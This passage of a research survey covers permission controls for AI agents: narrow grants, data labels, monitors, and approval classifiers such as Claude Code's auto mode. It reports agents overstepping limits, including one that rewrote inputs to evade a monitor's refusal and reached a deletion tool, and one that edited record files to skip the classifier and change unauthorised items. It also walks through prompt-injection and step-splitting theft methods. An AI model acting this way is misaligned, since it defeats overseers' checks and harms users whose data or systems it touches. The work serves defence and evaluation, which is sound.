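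The three leaks in 26 are not a general rate, because only one of the five workflows had a sink that outsiders could see. In three other workflows with visible sinks, 36 of 84 attacks got through. None did when every permitted sink was treated as internal. The attacks also came from text planted in tasks that honest users had set. A malicious employee would instead supply the task itself, from which the trusted software derives the first grant.

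A single mistake in that grant's list of sinks can undo most of the protection. With the narrowest workable grants, none of another 45 attacks succeeded. After the researchers added one outside web address "for convenience", 30 succeeded, and the other 15 failed only because they relied on revoked grants. Adding extra labels, an unused operation or more levels of delegation let no attacks through.

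### Why a check that ignores content can't close a visible sink

The code-review leaks illustrate a general limit, stated as Proposition 1 in *DelegateGuard*. If a check ignores a message's content and volume, and outsiders can see a permitted sink, some permitted action can leak a secret through that sink.

The check is a function A(h, p, o, L, s) of the holder, purpose, operation, labels and sink, with no term for the message itself. Suppose it allows an honest message x₀ to go to a visible sink s. If a message x₁ that contains a secret replaces x₀ and everything else stays the same, the result of A can't change, because none of its inputs has changed. The monitor therefore allows x₁, and anyone watching s can read it.

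The same argument applies to an intent gate that checks only the tool and the purpose. Sinha and Zaharia conceded this limit for Omnigent. A cap on message length would help a little, but an attacker could split a secret across several comments unless the cap applied to their total length.

Proposition 1's claim about "arbitrary secret content" is too strong if labels reliably follow the data. The proof keeps L fixed, which is reasonable in code review because the agent needs permission to discuss the flaw. But if the secret is a customer's phone number and L doesn't include customer data, an accurate label would make the action fail the test, so the secret gets out only if the agent can omit the label. The attack tests allow this, although the design elsewhere leaves labeling to the software that fetches the data and forbids agents to drop labels. With reliable labels, a visible sink can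 leak only the kinds of data that the grant already allows there.

### The customer list as sets

Suppose the company gives its agent a single grant with

L = {customer}, O = {read, write, invite}, S = {agent, shared}

where "agent" stands for the agent's working memory and "shared" for the folder that outsiders can join. The three steps then look like this:

| Step | Operation | Labels moved | Sink | Result |
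|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the customer table | read | {customer} | agent | allowed |
| Save a copy | write | {customer} | shared | allowed |
| Add the outsider | invite | ∅ | shared | allowed |

The invitation moves no data, so its label set is empty. The empty set is a subset of every L, so the label test can never stop that step.

Now suppose the company uses separate folders for backups and joint projects, as suggested earlier, and issues two grants:

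- Grant A: L = {customer}, O = {read, write}, S = {agent, backup}
- Grant B: L = ∅, O = {write, invite}, S = {project}

Let W be the folders where the agent can put customer data, and V the folders it can open to outsiders. The theft requires a folder in both, so it is possible only if

W ∩ V ≠ ∅

With the single grant, W and V are both {shared}, and the list can leak. With two grants, W is {backup} and V is {project}, so they have no folder in common. Neither set depends on the declared purpose, the order of the steps or the number of days between them, so splitting the plan into more steps does not help.

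This works only if the labels are accurate. If the agent holds both grants and can choose its own labels, it can read the table under grant A, declare that it is moving no labelled data, and write the list to the project folder under grant B. W becomes {backup, project}, and the outsider gets the list. The company needs either labels that the agent can't remove or two agents that can't pass data to each other.

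### Permissions that follow the data

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the labels harder to lose by attaching permissions to the data. In their example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the summary to a mailing list. The agent may use all four tools, but the salaries were for internal use only. They call this use of permitted tools to send out restricted data "permission laundering".

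Under ChainCaps, every piece of data carries a budget, which is the set of sinks it may still reach. When a tool t combines inputs x₁ to x_k into an output y, the budget of y is

B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(x_k)

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's output may ever be allowed. If the salaries may only be shown on screen and the web figures may go anywhere, the summary may only be shown on screen. An intersection can remove sinks but never add them, so no chain of tools can give data a sink that one of its sources lacked. This guarantee covers combinations that nobody thought of in advance, provided the software sees every movement of data.

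Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps with five models on 56 harmful and 26 honest tasks. It cut the attack success rate from 25–68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of honest tasks. Most of the remaining leaks used scripts or system commands to move data where ChainCaps could not track it. The results also depend on someone describing each tool and data source correctly. With careless descriptions, ChainCaps blocked only 27% of attacks in a separate test.

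ChainCaps would probably stop the customer list theft if the agent did it in one session. Once the model has read customer data, ChainCaps restricts whatever the model writes, including an invitation. But it can reset this restriction between tasks, which reduced wrongly blocked work on difficult honest tasks from 45% to 20%. Wednesday's invitation contains nothing derived from the customer table, so it would pass after a reset. The company would have to stop Tuesday's copy instead by leaving the shared folder out of the customer data's budget, as in the set example.

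Another way to track data is to look for copied text. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records text an agent has read and searches for it in later calls. In one test, the monitor refused a call based on a forged approval. The agent then rewrote the inputs, which had the same effect but no longer matched the recorded text, and reached a simulated tool for permanently deleting email. The monitor also refused at least one action in six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, mostly because legitimate tasks also involve copying text.

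### Predicting which permissions an agent could acquire

The set example assumed the grants stay fixed. If agents can create and pass on permissions, someone has to work out which permissions they might hold later. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this as the "safety" problem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that resource. Commands change the table, for example by letting a file's owner give someone else the right to read it. The safety problem is whether any sequence of commands could give a particular user a particular right.

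"Protection in Operating Systems" proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a sequence of permitted commands could give someone an access right they shouldn't have. In some systems the commands can imitate any computer program, so the algorithm would also have to predict whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a certain point, which is impossible.

The question is easier to answer for restricted systems. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system from the same year, by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, in which the time needed to answer it grows only in proportion to the system's size. The problem is also solvable if each command makes only one change. Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 proof about the difficulty of that case and gave a corrected one.

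Attenuation avoids the impossibility result because every later grant lies within one of the first grants. If none of the first grants includes an outside sink, no sequence of delegations can add one. A company can check this by reading the first grants.

The safety problem concerns rights to a named resource, though, and someone can steal data without gaining such a right. In the customer list theft, the outsider can never open the customer table, but opens a copy stored elsewhere. An analysis of who might gain access to the table would miss this theft unless it also included every place a copy could go.

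### Forbidding combinations of permissions

Financial firms have dealt with a similar problem among their own staff. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models the rule that an analyst who has seen one company's confidential files must not see a competitor's. The system puts competing companies in one conflict class. An analyst may open any file at first, but after reading Oil Company A's files can no longer open Oil Company B's. The analyst can still open a bank's files, because the bank doesn't compete with either oil company.

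This rule can forbid a combination while allowing either half of it. In the customer list example, the company could put the customer table and outside invitations in one conflict class. An employee whose agent read the table on Monday then could not use an agent to invite outsiders on Wednesday. Brewer and Nash apply the rule to the person rather than to each program the person uses, because otherwise an analyst could open competing files through two programs. For the same reason, the company has to keep one history for each employee across all agents and sessions.

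Two people could still get around the rule together. One analyst may read about Oil Company A and copy the information into the bank's files. A second analyst, who works on Oil Company B and the bank, can then read it there. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that people can't write to one company's files if they can read confidential information about another. This confines each company's information to its own files, and it would also prevent the employee from copying customer data into the shared folder. The rule is very strict, because an analyst who has read about two companies can't write to either one's files.

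Like other per-user records, this history fails if someone can switch accounts unnoticed. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this problem for AI services and concludes that if the service can refuse only a small share of requests, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed, even against an ideal defence that reads all past requests.

Separation of duty requires two people for a sensitive job, so that whoever enters a payment can't also approve it. If one employee had to request the copy and another the invitation, the malicious employee would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. The rule also helps against a hijacked agent, because the second person would see an invitation that nobody had asked for.

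AgentCap applies a version of this rule to agents by banning them from holding certain permissions together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's advance check examines each pair of permissions in a policy. A policy with n permissions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so their customer-service policy, with eight permissions, has 28 pairs, six of them prohibited. Their banking policy has 11 permissions and 55 pairs, nine of them prohibited.

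Pairs of permissions are quick to check, but the customer list theft uses three permissions, and the company may want to allow any two of them together. A backup, for example, needs both reading and copying. AgentCap converts a ban on three groups of permissions into bans on each pair within them, so a ban on the theft would also stop the backup.

### What a monitor can enforce while the agent runs

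A monitor that records past actions can forbid a specific combination of steps, even if each step is permitted on its own. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a policy that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it stops the program if the program tries to send a message in the second state.

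A thief could invite an outsider to a folder first and add the customer list later, so the monitor has to record which folders outsiders can open as well as which ones hold customer data. It then refuses any action that would leave customer data in a folder an outsider can open. Backups and collaboration can continue in different folders, and the rule works across separate jobs as long as the monitor's records are kept between them.

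Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only policies whose violation shows at a definite point in a single run. (These policies are called safety properties, a term unrelated to the safety problem of 1976.) The Chinese Wall and the folder rule both meet this condition. A ban on all information flow does not, because detecting a flow sometimes requires comparing what a program did with what it would have done if the secret had been different. A monitor can enforce such a ban only by applying a stricter rule, which also stops some harmless runs.

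Pandey and colleagues apply this to agents that follow a declared purpose. In their example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where it is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable alone, but someone who understands the pattern can infer why the user is busy from the slot offered.

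They prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any such leak, because a single run always complies with the policy and any alarm would be false. In their experiment, nine models judged the assistant's actions one at a time over 30 trials each. Eight never blocked a leaking run, and the ninth blocked three. When the researchers showed the models both runs together, eight detected every leak and the other detected 17 of 30.

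Limiting what the agent can read solves this problem without any detection. If the assistant receives only a list of free and busy times, the reason for a meeting can't influence the slot it offers. But the assistant also can't use the reason helpfully, for instance by leaving a gap after a difficult interview.

### Testing both approaches on the same tasks

These results show when each approach can work, but not how often harmful plans need a permission that honest work doesn't need. No published study appears to have tested both an intent gate and a set of narrow grants on the same split tasks. Developers mostly test each design on the kind of attack it is meant to stop.

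Ameur and colleagues tested both kinds of check on the same 200 attacks, but each attack altered a single call, so the test doesn't measure whether either kind stops a harmful plan split into permitted steps. A check that only compared the type of action with the user's request let every attack through. When the check also compared details such as recipients and file paths, 37% of attacks succeeded. Attacks also succeeded 37% of the time against a simplified version of CaMeL, and 18% of the time against a simplified version of Progent, which applies written rules to each tool's inputs. Ameur and colleagues wrote the simplified versions themselves and don't use the results to rank the original systems.

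Other studies have parts of the design needed to answer this question. Zheng and colleagues built seven multi-step workflows to test their rule that each detail must come from its proper source. Written rules without that requirement wrongly accepted all seven, and a set of independent guards accepted five. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) compares three ways of authorizing coding agents while keeping the model, tasks and arrangement of agents the same. However, its attacks are planted instructions rather than plans that a user has split into harmless-looking steps.

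Zhang and colleagues describe a comparison that researchers have not yet made. It would keep the harmful effect and the declaration fixed while varying the number of steps, their placement across sessions and the wording of the data. A defence that gave the same result each time would have what Zhang and colleagues call "decomposition invariance".

A test could start with the DecompBench tasks. Each agent would attempt every task both whole and split into steps, under four arrangements: no check, an intent gate, fixed grants, and fixed grants combined with a record of where data has gone. Kothamasu and colleagues estimate that one model takes about 15 hours to run the whole tasks and 36 hours to run the split ones, so four arrangements would take about 204 hours per model. With 253 tasks, a difference of around nine percentage points between two arrangements would be hard to attribute to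 chance.

For the result to mean anything, the people who write the grants should know the agents' ordinary jobs but not the harmful tasks. Otherwise they could remove whatever permissions the attacks need. The researchers should also replay recorded attacks through each check, because agents refuse most harmful tasks on their own when given them whole, which would make any check look good. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) raises the possibility that an agent blocked from one action could cause the same harm through other permitted actions, so the researchers should count completed harm instead of refused calls.

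Above all, each harmful task needs an honest counterpart that uses the same tools, such as sharing a list with a real auditor. In some pairs, both tasks will make identical calls to identical sinks, and no set of permissions can separate them. In others, the harmful task will need a sink or a kind of data that the honest one doesn't. If most pairs are like this, well-chosen grants could stop most split plans, whatever purpose the user declares. If most pairs are identical, narrowing permissions further would block as much honest work as theft, and companies would have to check what the messages contain and who receives them.

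## What narrow permissions cost, and whether people can set them

Every permission check depends on a decision about what the task requires, whether a user approves a plan, a model writes an intent certificate, or an operator lists the allowed sinks. Permissions that are too broad give little protection. Adding one web address to DelegateGuard's grants, for example, let 30 of 45 attacks through. But narrow permissions can block legitimate work, and stricter limits on Zhu and Wang's certificates eliminated more than half of the usable drafts. Surapani and colleagues therefore want evaluations to count false denials and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

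Many agents ask the user to approve or refuse each action before they take it.

### What 1,053 testers approved

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of how well people do this. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

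The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed, so combining both reviews would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth.

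The study is good evidence that people miss a bad command among many routine ones, even when it is plainly dangerous. It is weaker evidence about developers working on their own projects, who have something to lose. It also measures only missed bad commands, so a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier would have refused harmless commands in this study. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

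The result probably overstates how well people would catch split plans. If each of the three steps in the customer list theft looked as dangerous as the planted commands, and a reviewer had an independent 13.6% chance of refusing each one, all three would still pass about 64% of the time (0.864³ ≈ 0.645). The steps actually look routine, which makes them harder for both people and classifiers to catch.

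Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, but the program they tell it to use steals data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop that, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

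### What users do in ordinary sessions

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

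Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

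This comparison involves real work, but nobody assigned the sessions to a mode at random. People who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or may have used it for safer tasks. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, for instance, auto mode would look safer than it is. The difference supports the tester study but can't show how much of the reduction the classifier caused.

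*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, so the choice of default now affects many people. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Having seen few prompts, that user may be less tired than the testers were, but has to judge the cases where the agent and the classifier disagree most.

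### When the request leaves the target unclear

The classifier did much worse in an independent stress test, where the agent's actions were often wrong only because they affected the wrong item. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, fixed rules determined which items the user had authorized the agent to change.

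One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", in an environment that also contained active jobs and other people's jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the tasks in auto mode, and a second model judged whether each of its 253 changes stayed within the authorized set. A human reviewer agreed with that model on 44 of 50 sampled changes.

| | Unsafe changes allowed | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
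| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Changes the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits it didn't check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The last row reflects auto mode's exemption for file edits within the project, which Anthropic allows because developers can review and reverse them. When the agent in the test couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored items, which had the same effect. The test environment encouraged this by keeping those records in the project folder and making some commands hard to find, but some real projects also control live systems through files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested Claude Code version 2.1.288 in October and found that file operations already allowed in the working folder still skipped the classifier.

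Even among the changes it checked, the classifier allowed 70% of the unsafe ones. It doesn't receive tool results, so it may be unable to tell that job 4819 belongs to a colleague. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to signs of danger, such as a command affecting many items, without checking whether the user authorized each item. When the stakes were higher, it wrongly blocked 35% of safe changes, up from 9%, while the share of unsafe changes it missed fell only from 88% to 75%.

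The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely in auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. Each request was run only once, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 89%, or the 17% miss rate it reported in March for overeager actions in real use. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side, so their rate doesn't apply to everyday work. They tested one model and the April version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since given more information about the environment. But a check that recognises dangerous commands can still be poor at working out what a particular user permitted, and setting narrow permissions depends on working that out.

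### Progent: a model writes the rules and a solver checks changes

Software could spare people many of these decisions by writing narrow permissions for each task. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't allow.

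Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow reading messages and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the account name, the model limits posting to that account. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If the model follows that instruction, it proposes a rule that allows sending email.

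The current version, from May 2026, uses an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) is the set that the proposed rules would allow, a change takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any change that would allow a new call needs approval. The limit on the Slack account passes automatically, while the rules for reading messages and the rule for sending email go to an approver. The solver can prove that a change adds permissions, but it can't distinguish a legitimate addition from an attacker's.

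With GPT-4o, an older model, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed addition, to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee provides no protection under that setting, so the reduction must have come from the model's rules. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules, with no later changes, reduced the share of successful attacks to 2.5%.

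When a person reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. Anthropic's testers suggest that real reviewers often fall short of this. The workload may be small, since only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, but the number of prompts per day would depend on how often the rules change.

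*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when writing rules by hand, and because hostile text could lead the automatic updates to loosen the limits. The solver now flags any such loosening, but the approver still has to deal with it. The low attack rates are also weak evidence that the rules are narrow. *Ajar* (2026) points out that an attack success rate records only whether the attacker's own call went through. A policy could block that call and still allow many others that the task doesn't need.

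### MiniScope: choosing the smallest set of scopes

In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent submits a plan listing the calls it expects to make, and a solver, rather than a model, chooses the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers them. The user can then approve the scopes once, for the session, or permanently, or refuse them.

The choice is often less obvious than it sounds, because several scopes may allow the same call. In Google Calendar, this is true of 24 of the 37 available calls. MiniScope uses the services' public documentation to work out which scopes are broader than others, then minimises

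Σ cost(v) × x_v

where x_v is 1 if the agent gets scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and every call in the plan must be covered by at least one chosen scope. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it permits. This makes the result precise but not necessarily the safest, since a scope that permits one kind of deletion costs less than one that permits three kinds of reading. Developers can substitute another measure of cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best answer.

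Language models given the same plans and documentation tended to grant too many permissions. Depending on the model and the task, the scopes they chose allowed from 3% more calls than MiniScope's to more than twice as many. GPT-5 came closest to MiniScope, and current models may do better. Six of the official ChatGPT and Claude connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined also requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, was advertised only for reading messages but requested permission to change and delete them.

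MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks agents complete with it, so its results can't be compared with Progent's. MiniScope also doesn't restrict the inputs to tools, so once an agent has permission to send email, planted text can change the recipient without triggering another permission prompt.

One of their examples shows how a refusal can stop legitimate work along with an attack. A user asks an agent to reply to an email about an event, and the email contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. MiniScope asks for permission to send and delete messages. The user notices the request to delete and refuses, which ends the task before the agent sends the reply.

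### The renter who loses a deposit

Automatic policies can also be too narrow without any attack. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, one classifier removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. A second, based on Claude Haiku, did so in 11% but left more unneeded permissions in place. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a job needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. The same policy can contain both errors, so loosening or tightening all of it may not help much.

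A correct refusal can also cost the user money. Bhatia and Neuman imagine a renter whose agent is allowed to pay a holding deposit on a flat and send the required application documents. The agent pays the deposit, which the renter loses if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the renter's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds what the renter authorized and halts the process. The renter's data are safe, but the renter loses the deposit and gets only a generic error message as an explanation.

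A person in the same position could have negotiated, complained to the agency, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman want the monitor to pause before an irreversible loss rather than send the documents anyway. It would tell the renter what has been done and what can still be undone, and let the renter choose. They also propose that a permission to spend money include instructions for reversing the payment where possible. That would help with a pending charge but not with a forfeited deposit.

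The proposal is sensible for large, irreversible losses, but it has risks. The renter might be asleep when the question arrives. If an attacker caused the demand for documents, fear of losing the deposit would push the renter towards complying. Asking about every refusal would also bring back constant prompts.

### Granting permissions step by step

People may not need to choose all of an agent's permissions in advance. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* explains that the Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. Progent and MiniScope both work this way. If the initial permissions are too narrow, the agent can ask for another tool, which causes a delay instead of a failure.

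The objection to narrow permissions is that each request interrupts someone. Wang and colleagues describe how reorganising a login system, a single coding task, can produce dozens of permission prompts. Users respond by choosing "always allow", and since the products have no principled way to revoke permissions, the agent's authority only grows. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a tired user permanently allows a file-search tool while working on a sales project. The permission remains after the project ends, and the tool can also search the user's home folder.

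MiniScope's developers simulated this trade-off with three months of Gmail requests. Depending on the type of user, between 18% and 60% of requests required confirmation. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" saw only a few early prompts, because the agent soon had every permission it would request. Grouping related calls into scopes cut one simulated user's confirmations to a quarter of the number needed when each kind of call required separate approval. The simulated users were either a language model or followed fixed rules, so the results can't show whether people would read the prompts.

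Wang and colleagues still think people are indispensable, because only the user knows what the user wants. They cite research showing that agents' task success improved by up to 74% when they could ask clarifying questions. Their other argument, that products rely on human approval because it works better than automation, has weakened since their April survey, now that Claude Code leaves approvals to a classifier by default. Their point about intent is compatible with Anthropic's results, because a user may be the best person to say which branches to delete and still judge shell commands poorly after reviewing dozens of them.

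### Approving a plan or approving each action

This favours asking people fewer, more informative questions. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People evidently engage more with plans. However, Anthropic doesn't report why users rejected them, and many may have wanted the work done differently, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people notice more danger.

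A plan contains information that a single prompt leaves out. In the customer list example, the last prompt would cover only inviting an address to a shared folder. A plan for the whole job would show that the agent would first copy the customer table into that folder.

Plans also have gaps. As in the payment example, an agent often can't name the recipient until it has done part of the work. Planted text may also change what the agent does after approval. A reasonable compromise is to approve the plan once and ask again only when the agent needs something outside it, which is roughly how Progent treats additions to its rules. The second request should mention the earlier steps. "Invite this address to a folder that has held the customer list since Tuesday" is much easier to judge than the invitation alone. Extra context also helped Anthropic's classifier. Its miss rate on synthetic attacks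 by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, mainly about the code's surroundings and where data were going.

Neither kind of approval stops a malicious employee who is also the approver. An approver can see the combination in a plan only if the plan covers all three jobs.

A variation on Anthropic's tester study could measure the benefit of plans. Half the testers would review a harmful combination of routine steps as one plan, and the other half would review the same steps one by one. Both groups would also review harmless jobs, to count mistaken refusals. The published results don't include this comparison, so the case for plan approval rests on the information a plan contains and on the higher rejection rate.
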